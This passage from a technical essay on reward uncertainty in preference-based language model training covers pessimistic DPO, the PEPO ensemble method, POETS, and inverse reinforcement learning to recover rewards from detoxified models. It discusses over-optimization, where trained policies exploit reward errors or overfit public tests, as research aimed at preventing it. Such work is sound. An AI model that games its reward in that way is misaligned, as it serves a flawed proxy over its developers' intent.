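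Their other suggestion is a Bayesian policy, meaning a probability distribution over policies. This could work in principle, because each policy drawn from the distribution gives its own log-ratio reward for a response, and the spread of these rewards is a u that varies by response.

### From many rewards to one

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) provides a formula for turning a spread of rewards into a single reward to maximise. An imaginary opponent can replace the distribution of rewards for a response with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The worst case is the effective reward,

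−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the uncertain reward.

Suppose eight of ten estimates of a response's reward are 1 and the other two are −3, so their mean is 0.2. The effective reward is 0.06 at β = 10, −1.46 at β = 1 and −2.68 at β = 0.2. It approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest estimate as β shrinks. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The paper recommends this simpler version when there are few estimates, although it can be too pessimistic. In this example it gives −6.9 at β = 0.2, far below the lowest estimate. A variance calculated from only five estimates also has a typical error of about 71%.

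Using the same β for the opponent and the KL penalty is a simplification, and the paper notes that the two could differ. It also requires the spread to match how wrong the rewards are, which a standard reward model does not guarantee. With only one estimate, the effective reward is that estimate, so the formula leaves a single policy's log-ratio reward unchanged and gives back the same policy.

The formula simplifies when the rewards are log-ratios of several policies to the same reference. Then exp(−r/β) is π_ref/π, the reference cancels, and the resulting policy gives each response the harmonic mean of the policies' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the first policy's responses name a dose with probability 0.9, and those of a second policy, trained on different labels, do so with probability 0.6. Responses from the pessimistic combination name a dose 82% of the time. The paper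 also derives an optimistic effective reward, which gives the plain average of the two policies, or 75%.

Pessimism has made the model more likely to name a dose. The two runs' probabilities differ by a factor of 4 for a referral but only by a factor of 1.5 for naming a dose, so the formula treats the referral as the more uncertain response. Most people would consider the referral safer, but the formula doesn't account for that.

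The unknown prompt constants matter here too, because they change how much weight each run gets. Depending on their values, the combined policy could name a dose 60% to 90% of the time. PEPO, the ensemble method of Barla and colleagues, aligns the constants before combining its policies.

### What different penalties would measure

If a developer trains several policies on different samples of the labels, the spread of their extracted rewards measures how much the reward depends on which labels were collected and on chance in training. The spread doesn't capture errors that all the policies share, like the wrong ranking of paraphrases that Razin and colleagues found in every training run. Zhai and colleagues found that reward models built as small add-ons to the same network were too similar to give useful uncertainties, so they added a term to the training loss that pushes the models apart.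 This increases the spread, but part of the spread then reflects the strength of that term rather than the evidence.

Another source is a posterior over rewards, a probability distribution that an analyst infers from samples of the policy's behaviour. Its spread measures how many rewards could explain that behaviour, given the analyst's assumptions about how the policy responds to a reward. More samples reduce the spread, even if the policy is pursuing the wrong goal.

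Testing the policy in new environments can show which of the remaining rewards is right. Until then, u could be high for actions on which those rewards disagree. But for the agent that heads for red furniture, the tests would remove the disagreement and with it the penalty on furniture. A penalty that measures distance from the intended reward needs information about that reward, such as new human labels on the policy's own responses.

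### Where the algebra stops holding

In tasks with several steps, a penalty that is constant within one state can still change behaviour in an earlier state. With λ = 1, the delivery robot goes right 69% of the time. Unloading is the only action in the storeroom, so a penalty of 1 on unloading cannot change what the robot does there. But the penalty halves the Q-value of the right corridor from 1.8 to 0.9, and the robot then goes right only 48% of the time. The log-ratio also measures something different in these tasks. Brekelmans and colleagues show that, at the optimum, the opponent's worst alteration equals the action's advantage. For a KL penalty this alteration is the log-ratio at that step, so subtracting u from it lowers an estimate of the advantage, not the reward.

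Even text has this problem if each token counts as a step. Liu and colleagues' blend is exact for whole responses, but models generate text one token at a time, and blending each token's probabilities separately is only an approximation. They report that the blended models still behave very similarly to models retrained with the new weight.

The log-ratio reward gives back the original policy π in any environment with the same states and actions. With each step's log-ratio as its reward, the objective is −β times the divergence from π in the states the agent visits, whatever the transition probabilities are, so π is the best policy. The zero-value reward led to the same forecast for the two-state agent, and that forecast is wrong if the agent has the destination reward.

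The extracted reward also differs from the training reward if training did not reach the optimum, and the same penalty then has a different effect. Suppose the training reward for naming a dose is 4 higher than for the referral, which would make the model name a dose 98% of the time, but training stopped at 90%. A penalty of 3 on naming a dose reduces this to 73% under the training reward and to 31% under the extracted one. The extracted reward can also overstate the gap. If the true gap is 1 but the model memorised a few labels and names a dose 99% of the time, the same penalty reduces this to 83% under the extracted reward, compared with 12% under the training reward.

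## Pessimism from ensembles of preference-trained policies

Penalizing uncertainty requires probabilities from more than one policy, which can come from an ensemble of policies trained on different parts of the preference data. The lowest of their log-ratio rewards can then serve as a lower bound. The main aim of this work is to prevent over-optimization in DPO.

### How DPO over-optimizes

Barla and colleagues trained language models with DPO for several epochs (passes over the data). After each epoch, a judge model compared the trained model's responses with the original model's. For every base model they tried, the trained model's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply. Stopping training when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest did not solve this, because checkpoints with a higher loss often had a better win rate.

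The DPO loss itself causes part of the problem. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse datasets in which a preferred response never appears elsewhere as a rejected one. This is common when each prompt has only one or a few labelled pairs. Training then widens the gap between the two responses without limit, as in the earlier example of a pair with one label. Changing β affects how fast the gap grows but does not bound it.

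The loss also depends only on the gap, so it can be tiny for a policy that almost never gives the preferred response. Suppose the reference gives three responses equal probability, β is 1, and the only label prefers A to B. A policy that gives A 90%, B 9% and C 1% has a loss of 0.095. A policy that gives A 0.1%, B 0.0001% and C 99.9% has a loss of 0.001, although it nearly always gives a response that no labeller saw. Fisch and colleagues prove a similar result for a very simple language model that ignores word order. If labellers preferred "the cat sat quietly" to "the cat sat loudly", long training would move probability towards "quietly quietly quietly quietly".

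### A worst case over every policy that fits the labels

Fisch and colleagues propose a pessimistic version of DPO that trains only one policy. In theory, it considers every policy whose DPO loss is within some tolerance of the minimum. Each of these has its own log-ratio reward, and an imaginary opponent picks the one that is worst for the developer. The developer looks for the policy π that maximises

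min over these rewards: expected reward of π − expected reward of π_ref − β KL(π, π_ref).

Subtracting the reference policy's reward removes the unknown constant for each prompt.

To solve this, suppose the opponent has to pick a reward r first. The developer's best reply is the policy π_r that is optimal for r, and the derivation of DPO showed that its expected reward minus its KL penalty is β log Z(x). The expected reward of the reference policy is β log Z(x) − β KL(π_ref, π_r), because r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The difference between the two is

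β KL(π_ref, π_r).

So the opponent picks the reward whose policy is closest to the reference. The answer is the same if the developer moves first, because the average of two rewards that fit the labels fits at least as well as the worse of the two. The most cautious choice is the policy closest to the reference among those that fit the labels almost equally well. A developer can approximate it by adding γ KL(π_ref, π) to the DPO loss, where a larger γ corresponds to a larger tolerance.

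Fisch and colleagues also state this result for any finite list of rewards, but it can fail for such lists. If the list contains only two opposite rewards, the reference policy has the best worst case, but it is not optimal for either reward.

The extra term gives DPO a finite optimum. Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability, β is 1, and the only label prefers B. Plain DPO pushes the probability of B towards 100%. With the extra term, that probability stops at (1 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is 75% if γ = 1 and 95% if γ = 0.1. In their experiments, Fisch and colleagues raised γ from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training, and in this example even 0.01 would let B reach 99.5%. Ten labels that all prefer B would give the same results as one, because the loss is an average over labels. The developer chooses the tolerance, and it does not measure how much evidence there is.

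Fisch and colleagues tested pessimistic DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They relabelled all the pairs with a reward model and treated that model as the true reward. It preferred the longer summary in 61% of examples. To simulate a length bias, they selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They compared pessimistic DPO with several methods that first train an explicit reward model and then fit the policy's log-ratio gaps to that model's gaps. Pessimistic DPO had no advantage over these methods, and they take this to suggest that fitting to an explicit model is itself important. The worst case in pessimistic DPO uses only the evidence that DPO already has.

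### How PEPO combines its policies

PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization) bases its pessimism on disagreement between policies. Barla and colleagues split the preference data into L equal, non-overlapping parts and train one policy on each. The policies are low-rank adapters, small sets of weights added to one frozen language model. Each adapter increases the number of weights by 0.5% to 1.5%, so an ensemble needs little more memory than a single policy.

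Each policy trains with a slightly altered DPO loss,

−log σ(gap + λ),

where the gap is the log-ratio reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The shift λ is positive, so a smaller gap is enough to explain the same labels. In the theoretical version, λ depends on how often the pair occurs in that policy's share of the data, and its effect is to add two imaginary losses to the response's record. If A beat B in 3 of 4 comparisons, the usual gap would be log 3 = 1.10. With two more losses, A has won 3 of 6 and the gap is 0. If A won 75 of 100, the gap only falls from 1.10 to 1.02.

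PEPO then gives each response the lowest log-ratio reward that any of the L policies assigns to it, and finds the best policy for this reward under the usual KL penalty. The reference probabilities cancel, so the resulting policy gives each response the smallest probability that any of the L policies gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the reference is uniform over three responses, and two policies were trained on different halves of the data:

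| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Policy 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Smallest probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| PEPO, after rescaling | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Plain average | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

B is now the most likely response, although it is not the most likely under either policy alone. It has the highest worst-case reward because its reward is the same under both.

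The example assumes that the two policies have the same unknown constant. In general they don't, and then the lowest reward can be misleading. Suppose responses A and B occur in the data and C does not. Policy 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while Policy 2 gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Both policies rate A and B as equally good, and they differ only about C. Taking the smaller probability for each response gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the combined policy would choose C half the time, even though a pessimistic policy should be cautious about untested responses.

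PEPO corrects this by subtracting an average from each policy's rewards for a prompt. It averages the policy's rewards over the responses to that prompt in the parts of the data that the policy did not train on. With β = 1, the rewards of A and B become 0 under both policies. The reward of C becomes −0.69 under Policy 1 and 2.08 under Policy 2, so its lowest reward is −0.69, and the combined policy gives C 20% of the time.

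Rescaling, like computing Z(x), requires a sum over all possible responses. PEPO avoids this sum by rejection sampling. It draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the smallest probability any policy gives that response, divided by the probability under the policy it was drawn from. In the table's example, 70% of the draws from Policy 1 are A, and PEPO accepts one in seven of them. It also accepts every B and C, so it accepts 40% of all draws, and the accepted responses follow the rescaled distribution.

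The acceptance rate falls as the policies disagree more. Suppose Policy 1 gives A 98% and Policy 2 gives B 98%, with 1% each for the other responses. The lower of the two probabilities is then 1% for every response, so the combined policy gives each response a third of the time, even C, which both policies gave only 1%. PEPO would accept only 3% of draws in this case, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" after too many rejected attempts. With a limit of 16 attempts, it would do so 61% of the time. This seems a sensible addition, since the rescaled probabilities no longer show how low the lower bounds were.

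For real language models, exact sampling was too slow. The acceptance rate fell towards zero during training, and evaluating one model took about 80 hours on a single graphics processor. The paper's main experiments therefore used a shortcut, which cut this to about 1.25 hours. At each step, the shortcut takes the lowest probability that any policy gives each possible next token, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. Barla and colleagues prove that this is even more pessimistic than taking the minimum over whole responses. But it leaves out the alignment constants, which cannot be computed for prompts outside the data even in the theoretical version. A problem like the one with C could therefore occur at individual tokens.

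### What PEPO's bound covers

Barla and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for every prompt and response, PEPO's estimated gap is no higher than the labellers' gap. The labellers' gap is the response's true reward minus the average true reward of the responses in the data, where the true reward is the one that generates the labels. The estimated gap replaces the response's reward with its lowest value across the policies, and the rewards of the data's responses with their highest values. The result therefore bounds sampling error but does not show whether the labellers' reward is the intended one.

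The lemma assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy learns a separate probability for each entry in a finite table of prompts and responses, so evidence about one response does not generalize to similar ones. Part of the proof also seems to assume too much, because it lets each policy match the adjusted win rate of every pair separately. This works if each response occurs in only one comparison. But if the labels compare A with B, B with C and A with C, the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps, and noisy win rates will usually not add up this way.

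The lemma also needs many policies. In the proof, the chance that *none* of L policies underestimates a given gap is at most exp(−2L/7), which is 42% for L = 3. A guarantee for all pairs at once needs a much larger L. With one prompt, 20 possible responses and 95% confidence, the formula gives L = 32, and a language model has vastly more than 20 possible responses. The experiments used two to four policies, so the lemma motivates their lower bound but does not guarantee it.

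What the lower bound achieves in theory is a weaker requirement on the data. Suppose 4% of the data's responses are A, 93% are B and 3% are C, and B is the best. *Single-policy* coverage measures how well the data cover one particular policy, by averaging over prompts the sum of

(the policy's probability)² / (the data's probability)

over all responses. For the policy that always gives B, it is 1/0.93 = 1.08. *All-policy* coverage is the highest value of this measure for any policy, here 1/0.03 = 33, for the policy that always gives C. Without pessimism, the guarantee depends on all-policy coverage. PEPO's guarantee depends on the coverage of the policy one wants to match. In this case, that reduces the number of labels needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 31, if everything else is equal.

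The number of labels in the guarantee also grows with the number of prompts, with the square of the number of possible responses, and exponentially with the range of the reward. Barla and colleagues say the most important open problem is to prove a similar result for general classes of policies, such as neural networks.

### How PEPO performed

Two earlier methods have similar guarantees but require the policy that produced the data, or one close to it. Chi-squared PO assumes that the reference policy produced the data. It adds a penalty on the chi-squared divergence from the reference, which under this assumption equals the coverage measure above minus one. SFT+DPO adds a loss term that raises the probability of the responses in the data, and assumes that the developer has a policy close to the one that produced them.

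Barla and colleagues use the three responses above to show what goes wrong when these assumptions fail. When the reference matched the data, chi-squared PO and PEPO both outperformed DPO. They then kept the data but switched to a reference that gave B a probability of 0.025%. Chi-squared PO discounted the high estimate for B because B was rare under the reference, and it picked a worse response. PEPO found B because its policies agreed that B was good.

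The main comparison used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. GPT-4 scored the responses, and the preferred one in each pair is the one with the highest score. The evaluation used AlpacaEval2, a set of 805 prompts, with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters as the judge. The win rates against the original model, at each method's best epoch, were:

| Base model | PEPO | Chi-squared PO | SFT+DPO |
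|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the differences are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. But all the runs used one random seed, and choosing the best epoch on the same benchmark used to compare the methods inflates every method's score. PEPO's most useful property may be that it is less sensitive to the choice of epoch. With enough policies, its win rate rose and then levelled off, while DPO's fell.

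Three policies were enough for this on Llama, and two on the 7-billion-parameter models. On those smaller models, using more policies made the results worse, which Barla and colleagues expected because each policy then trains on less data. In a simulation with one prompt and 20 possible responses, they found the best response with every value of L they tried. L = 3 worked best, although the lemma requires 32 at 95% confidence.

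In the language-model experiments, the shift λ was 0.1 for every pair, however many labels the pair had, and changing it made no substantial difference. Barla and colleagues regard the minimum over the policies as the main source of pessimism.

One of their results makes it less clear that pessimism is what helps. To speed up rejection sampling, they replaced the minimum with the average probability minus η times the standard deviation across the policies. Their proof needs η = √(L − 1) for L policies. With two policies this is 1, which gives exactly the minimum. But η = 0.1 worked better in practice, and rejection sampling with it had a higher win rate than DPO and the token-level shortcut. In the table's example, η = 0.1 gives A 39%, B 21% and C 39%, which is almost the plain average. Averaging several policies smooths out their individual errors even without pessimism. Testing PEPO against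 a plain average of the same policies would show how much averaging and pessimism each contribute.

### Testing whether disagreement tracks error

A lower bound from an ensemble is only useful if the policies disagree more where their rewards are less accurate. Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, checked this for log-ratio rewards. POETS trains an ensemble of policies by reinforcement learning on scored outputs, not on preference pairs. The policies share most of their weights, but each has its own small adapter on the last layer. To make the policies differ, POETS weights each output separately for each policy by a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. For a given policy, about 37% of outputs get zero weight and some count several times. In an ablation, the policies diversified less when this random weighting was weaker.

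Menet and colleagues tested this on three tasks in which a model designs molecules and software scores them. For each molecule, they computed the variance of the ensemble's log-ratio rewards and the squared difference between the ensemble's average reward and the software's score. Both were computed relative to the average of a group of outputs, which removes the unknown constant. The correlations between the variance and the squared difference were 0.47, 0.50 and 0.47 on the three tasks.

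If errors are normally distributed and the variances are exactly right, the correlation is at most 1/√3, or 0.577, because even a perfect error bar predicts only the typical size of an error, and a particular error may happen to be close to zero. The main text describes the result as near-perfect, which is a little generous, but the variance was clearly informative.

This supports using disagreement to rank rewards by how uncertain they are, but a lower bound also needs the right width. Halving every policy's deviation from the ensemble average would leave the correlation unchanged but make a bound built from these deviations far too narrow. The errors are also measured against the training reward, which comes from software that estimates whether a molecule will bind to its target using models trained on earlier data. The ensemble's variance does not reflect mistakes in those models.

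POETS uses the variance to explore rather than to be cautious. For each output, it picks one policy at random and samples from it. This strategy, called Thompson sampling, tends to try options that might be good. With the two policies in the PEPO table, POETS would give A and C 40% of the time each, while PEPO gives them 25% each. Exploration makes sense here because POETS can score new outputs during training.

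POETS nevertheless reduced a form of over-optimization. Menet and colleagues trained a model on 175 programming problems, rewarding it for passing public tests (about 3 per problem on average), and then evaluated it on about 37 private tests. Standard reinforcement learning with an extra adapter of the same kind overfitted to the public tests, while the gains from POETS carried over to the private ones. POETS uses no lower bound, so this is another reason to separate the effect of having several policies from that of pessimism.

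### Whether conservative training can backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that caution at one stage of training can make over-optimization worse at the next. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β (0.31, 1.00 and 2.38), treating a higher β as more conservative. They then trained each resulting model further by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The reward was the average score of three small reward models, and the measure of true performance was the share of correct answers.

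They measure damage as the gap between two ratios: the reward models' current score relative to its starting value, and the current accuracy relative to its starting value. They summed this gap over the run wherever it was positive. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 in order of increasing β, which they take to show that more conservative DPO leads to more damage.

The evidence for this is weak. Each of the three values of β had only one run, without error bars, and three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six. The gap was negative for most of training. By Sahoo and colleagues' definition, this means that accuracy had grown more than the score, although they interpret it as the reward models overestimating true performance. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, which a starting accuracy of zero could explain. The formula adds about one ten-millionth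 to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero, so a later accuracy of 36% would become a ratio of about 3 million. Such steps add nothing to the total, which counts only positive gaps, so the low-β run may look good because of how the measure handles a starting accuracy of zero.

Their explanation has problems too. They say a high β reduces the policy's entropy, which makes its responses less varied, and that the reward models disagree on these responses. But their appendix derives that entropy does not fall as β rises, and the measured entropies were almost the same for all three models. They did find more disagreement among the reward models at higher β, with average standard deviations of 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09. However, the weight of the penalty in the later stage also depended on β, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points.

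Even if the effect is real, it would not tell us much about PEPO. The conservatism in this experiment comes from a stronger pull towards a reference, not from a lower bound on a reward, and the later stage maximised the *average* of the three reward models. Maximising their lowest score would have tested pessimism directly. PEPO also has no natural second stage, because its output is a rule for combining several policies, not a single set of weights that could be trained further. The result would matter more for pessimistic DPO, which produces one policy and makes it cautious by pulling it towards the reference. It would be worth checking how such a policy behaves when it is trained further on a different reward.

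### What the policies cannot disagree about

Disagreement between the policies doesn't reveal errors they all share, including errors in the labels. Suppose labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a careful right one 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of the wrong answer. A developer has 1,000 labels for this pair and gives 250 to each of four policies. The share of labels for the wrong answer will vary by about 2.5 percentage points between policies. Even with PEPO's two extra losses, the lowest of the four gaps will typically be about 1.2. This is a valid lower bound on the labellers' gap, but it still strongly favours the wrong answer. With more labels, the lowest gap would rise towards 1.39.

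The labels in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's scores, so the bound in the PEPO experiments is at best a bound on what GPT-4 prefers. If GPT-4 consistently overrates some kind of answer, every part of the data contains that error in about the same proportion. The policies also share a frozen base model, and they will probably share any tendency that comes from it or from the DPO loss.

The length experiments by Fisch and colleagues are the closest evidence on how to get useful disagreement within an ensemble. They tested an ensemble of five explicit reward models as well as pessimistic DPO. Each model was trained on a different subset of the same data, chosen so that the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. In the hardest settings, where the training data mostly favoured short summaries and the true reward did not, the ensemble generally did better than any method with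 a single reward model. The policy often ended up closest to a reward model with the opposite length bias to the training data. An ensemble made from several checkpoints of one reward model gave no improvement.

Random splits like PEPO's would not have produced this kind of disagreement. If the longer summary wins in 30% of 30,000 pairs, three random parts will each have a share within about half a percentage point of 30%. All three policies will learn the same thing about length, and the lowest of their rewards will contain the same bias. Fisch and colleagues got disagreement because they chose the subsets by length, which they could do because they had created the bias themselves. A developer who does not suspect a particular bias would have no reason to split the data that way.

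Choosing the subsets also worked because each label was correct by the standard of the experiment, and only the selection of pairs was misleading. The reward model that defined the true reward favoured longer summaries. If readers wanted short ones, all five reward models would still have learned from labels with the wrong preference. A policy that matched the true reward better would have counted as an improvement, even though readers would have liked it less.

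## Inverse reinforcement learning on a detoxified language model

Fisch and colleagues could measure the bias in their rewards because they had chosen the true reward, but an auditor of a finished language model usually has only its outputs. In a series of studies, a group at Imperial College London trained small language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. The group could check what it recovered against the classifier.

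*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) recovered a single reward. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) recovered a probability distribution over rewards, which a pessimistic method could use to build a lower bound.

### One reward from pairs of texts

Max-margin inverse reinforcement learning looks for feature weights that make the expert's behaviour score higher than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Joselowitz and colleagues applied it to two public language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The features are the model's frozen internal representation of a text, so the method learns only the weights. It trains on pairs of texts, where the preferred text represents the detoxified model and the rejected text represents the model before detoxification.

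If x is the reward of the preferred text minus that of the rejected one, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative. Ranking a pair the wrong way by 1 adds 2 to the loss, while ranking it the right way by 1 subtracts 1. This loss does not fix the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the loss by ten, which lowers it further if it is negative. The experiments also used a minimum margin of 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger. The average recovered rewards were 11.1 for non-toxic comments and 1.1 for toxic ones with the smaller model, and 7.1 and −18.6 with the larger. A safety penalty of 15 would outweigh the difference of 10 with the smaller model but not the difference of 25.7 with the larger.

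The abstract reports accuracies of up to 85% in predicting human preferences, but the results section gives 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. The 85% matches the appendix, where the larger model's reward correctly classifies 95.2% of the toxic comments and 74.0% of the non-toxic ones in a balanced test set of 500, an average of 84.6%. The smaller model's reward correctly classifies 50.0% and 99.2%, an average of 74.6%, which is almost ten points below its result in the main text.

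Much of the difference may come from the cutoff between toxic and non-toxic, which the appendix appears to set at a reward of zero. If the rewards in each class were normally distributed with the reported means and spreads, a cutoff at zero would classify about 69% of comments correctly for the smaller model and 87% for the larger. The best cutoffs would classify about 83% and 91% correctly, closer to the figures in the results section. With the smaller model's reward, blocking every comment that scores below zero would let half of the toxic comments through.

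The recovered rewards were also more sensitive to wording than the classifier's scores. When Joselowitz and colleagues paraphrased a polite notice about deleting a Wikipedia article, the classifier's score went from 5.21 to 5.28, while the larger model's recovered reward fell from 18.3 to 7.8.

To test whether the recovered rewards were useful, they trained the original models again, using these rewards in place of the classifier. The table shows how often the models then wrote toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic text. The last column is for rewards recovered after a failed detoxification run.

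| Model | Before training | Trained on the classifier | Trained on the recovered reward | Trained on a reward from a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| 410 million | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the classifier. For the larger model, the classifier hardly reduced toxicity, so matching it is a weak test.

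Joselowitz and colleagues also kept the reward from each of 60 training epochs. Eight of these rewards classified comments about equally well, with F1 scores above 0.80, but some mainly gave high scores to non-toxic text and others mainly gave low scores to toxic text. They see this variety as a strength because each reward might reflect a different human preference, and they suggest that a developer could choose one or combine several. But a reward that gives 10 to non-toxic text and 0 to toxic text differs only by a constant from one that gives 0 and −10, so both have the same best policy. The 60 rewards are also successive checkpoints of one run, so their spread need not resemble the range of rewards that fit the model's behavior.

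### Where the answer came from

Joselowitz and colleagues describe the training pairs in their method as outputs of the detoxified models, but their training details describe sentences from Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic, used in place of perfect demonstrations. If the training used those sentences, the recovered reward is a toxicity classifier trained on human labels, and it would have come out much the same if nobody had detoxified anything. The accuracy figures would then not be good evidence about the detoxified models.

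The results fit this reading. On the test comments, the larger model's reward agreed with the human labels 84.6% of the time, but with the classifier, the actual training reward, only 72.0% of the time. The classifier itself agreed with the human labels 83.4% of the time, as calculated from the reported breakdown. Two classifiers with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree with each other about 73% of the time. A reward read out of a policy trained on the classifier should share some of the classifier's mistakes, but this one apparently shared no more than chance would produce. The larger model also gave the more accurate reward, although its training had barely changed how often it wrote toxic text.

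A smaller demonstration in the same paper does use model outputs, but it selects them by toxicity. A Pythia model learned to complete sentences such as "The neighbour is ..." with an adjective, and reinforcement learning then cut its toxic adjectives from 151 in 500 completions to none. The inverse step treated the trained model's non-toxic outputs as preferred and only the earlier model's toxic outputs as rejected. Any method that learns to tell the two groups apart will therefore produce a reward that penalizes toxicity.

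The failed runs, in which the toxicity of the text was nearly the same before and after training, are more informative. The reward recovered from the smaller model classified every test comment as non-toxic, and the one from the larger model identified only 18.4% of the toxic comments. Joselowitz and colleagues conclude that the method can reveal a flawed training run. It did here, but running a toxicity classifier on the outputs would have revealed the same flaw.

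Later studies by the group label texts by which model wrote them. The original model and the detoxified model each continue every prompt, and the detoxified model's continuation counts as preferred whether or not it is less toxic. This comes closer to reading a reward out of a policy, because if training had made the model more toxic, the same procedure would return a reward for toxicity.

We can work out what reward this comparison would give if nothing limited its form. Suppose an analyst sees two texts, one from the expert policy π_E and one from the baseline π_B, and has to say which is which. Ignoring the prompt, the odds that the first text is the expert's are

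[π_E(o₁)/π_B(o₁)] / [π_E(o₂)/π_B(o₂)].

The Bradley-Terry model gives the same odds if the reward of a text is log(π_E/π_B). This is the log-ratio reward of direct preference optimization with β = 1, but estimated from samples instead of computed from the weights. It reflects every difference between the two models, including style, length and choice of topic.

The choice of prompts still partly determines which reward is recovered. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) used only prompts with a high toxicity score, so that detoxification would show up clearly. They acknowledge that the resulting reward is specialised to that task and may miss other preferences the model learned. Joselowitz and colleagues advise auditors of an unknown model to choose prompts that capture the property of interest, which works only for auditors who already know what to look for.

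Patel and colleagues also show that a reward can classify toxicity better while resembling the training reward less. Their method gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They compared the recovered reward with the classifier's score using STARC, a distance that ignores shifts and changes of scale and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for exact opposites. A standard maximum-entropy method had an F1 score of 0.760 and a distance of 0.709. The new method had the best F1 score, 0.802, when it picked out difficult pairs without toxicity labels, although its distance was higher, at 0.822. Patel and colleagues describe this version as the most faithful, but their table shows the opposite. The version with the lowest distance, 0.628, used true toxicity labels to find the difficult pairs, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal would not have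 those labels.

In the retraining test, 360-million-parameter models trained on the new method's reward wrote toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for those trained on a standard recovered reward and 4% for those trained with the classifier as the reward.

### A distribution over rewards

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns a probability to every candidate reward instead of choosing one. It multiplies the prior, which is each reward's probability before seeing any behaviour, by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour under that reward. Rescaling the product gives the posterior.

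Suppose a reward is θ times the politeness of a text, and the two texts in each pair differ in politeness by 1. The expert wrote the politer text in 95 of 100 pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the likelihood is highest at θ = log(95/5) = 2.94. With a very wide prior, the posterior is roughly normal, with mean 2.94 and standard deviation √(1/95 + 1/5) = 0.46.

Bou and colleagues do this with one weight for each feature in the language model's internal representation. The reward is again a weighted sum of frozen features, and each weight has a normal prior centred on zero. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so they approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. They split the pairs into five equal parts and update on one part at a time, using each posterior as the next prior.

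They trained experts from six models with between 70 million and about a billion parameters, and later added an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The original models wrote toxic continuations on 12% to 26% of a set of risky prompts, and most of the trained ones on 2% or fewer. A second test replaced toxicity with helpfulness, using an existing helpfulness reward model as the known answer. The results for the two Llama models were:

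| | Toxicity, 1 billion | Toxicity, 8 billion | Helpfulness, 1 billion | Helpfulness, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| AUROC, single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error, pairs | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Calibration error, single texts | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| Log-determinant of the posterior | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

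AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good text, such as a non-toxic one, gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen bad one. Calibration error is the average gap between a predicted probability and how often the prediction comes true. The average rewards of toxic and non-toxic texts were 1.33 standard deviations apart for the smaller model and 1.82 for the larger, which are large effects. The helpfulness rewards were clearly less reliable for single texts, and the larger model did not improve them.

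Some of the calibration figures that Bou and colleagues report for pairs cannot be right as they stand. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Every wrongly ranked pair adds at least 0.25 to the sum before averaging, because the model gave the true outcome a probability below one half. If 24.8% of pairs are wrong, the Brier score must be at least 0.062, but the reported score is 0.053. The same problem affects all four columns of the table. The accuracies and the Brier scores must come from different pairs or different predictions, so it is hard to tell how far the pairwise probabilities can be trusted. The figures for single texts do not have this problem.

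The pairwise accuracy also suggests that the reward reflects more than toxic language. If the original model writes something toxic 26% of the time (the highest starting rate in the study) and the expert never does, then toxicity identifies the expert's text in 26% of pairs. Guessing on the rest gives an overall accuracy of 63%, well below the reward's 75.2%. The expert's acceptable texts may also be milder than the original model's, which could explain some of the gap. Other habits that the expert picked up in training may explain the rest, but the evaluation measured only toxicity.

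### What the narrowing posterior measures

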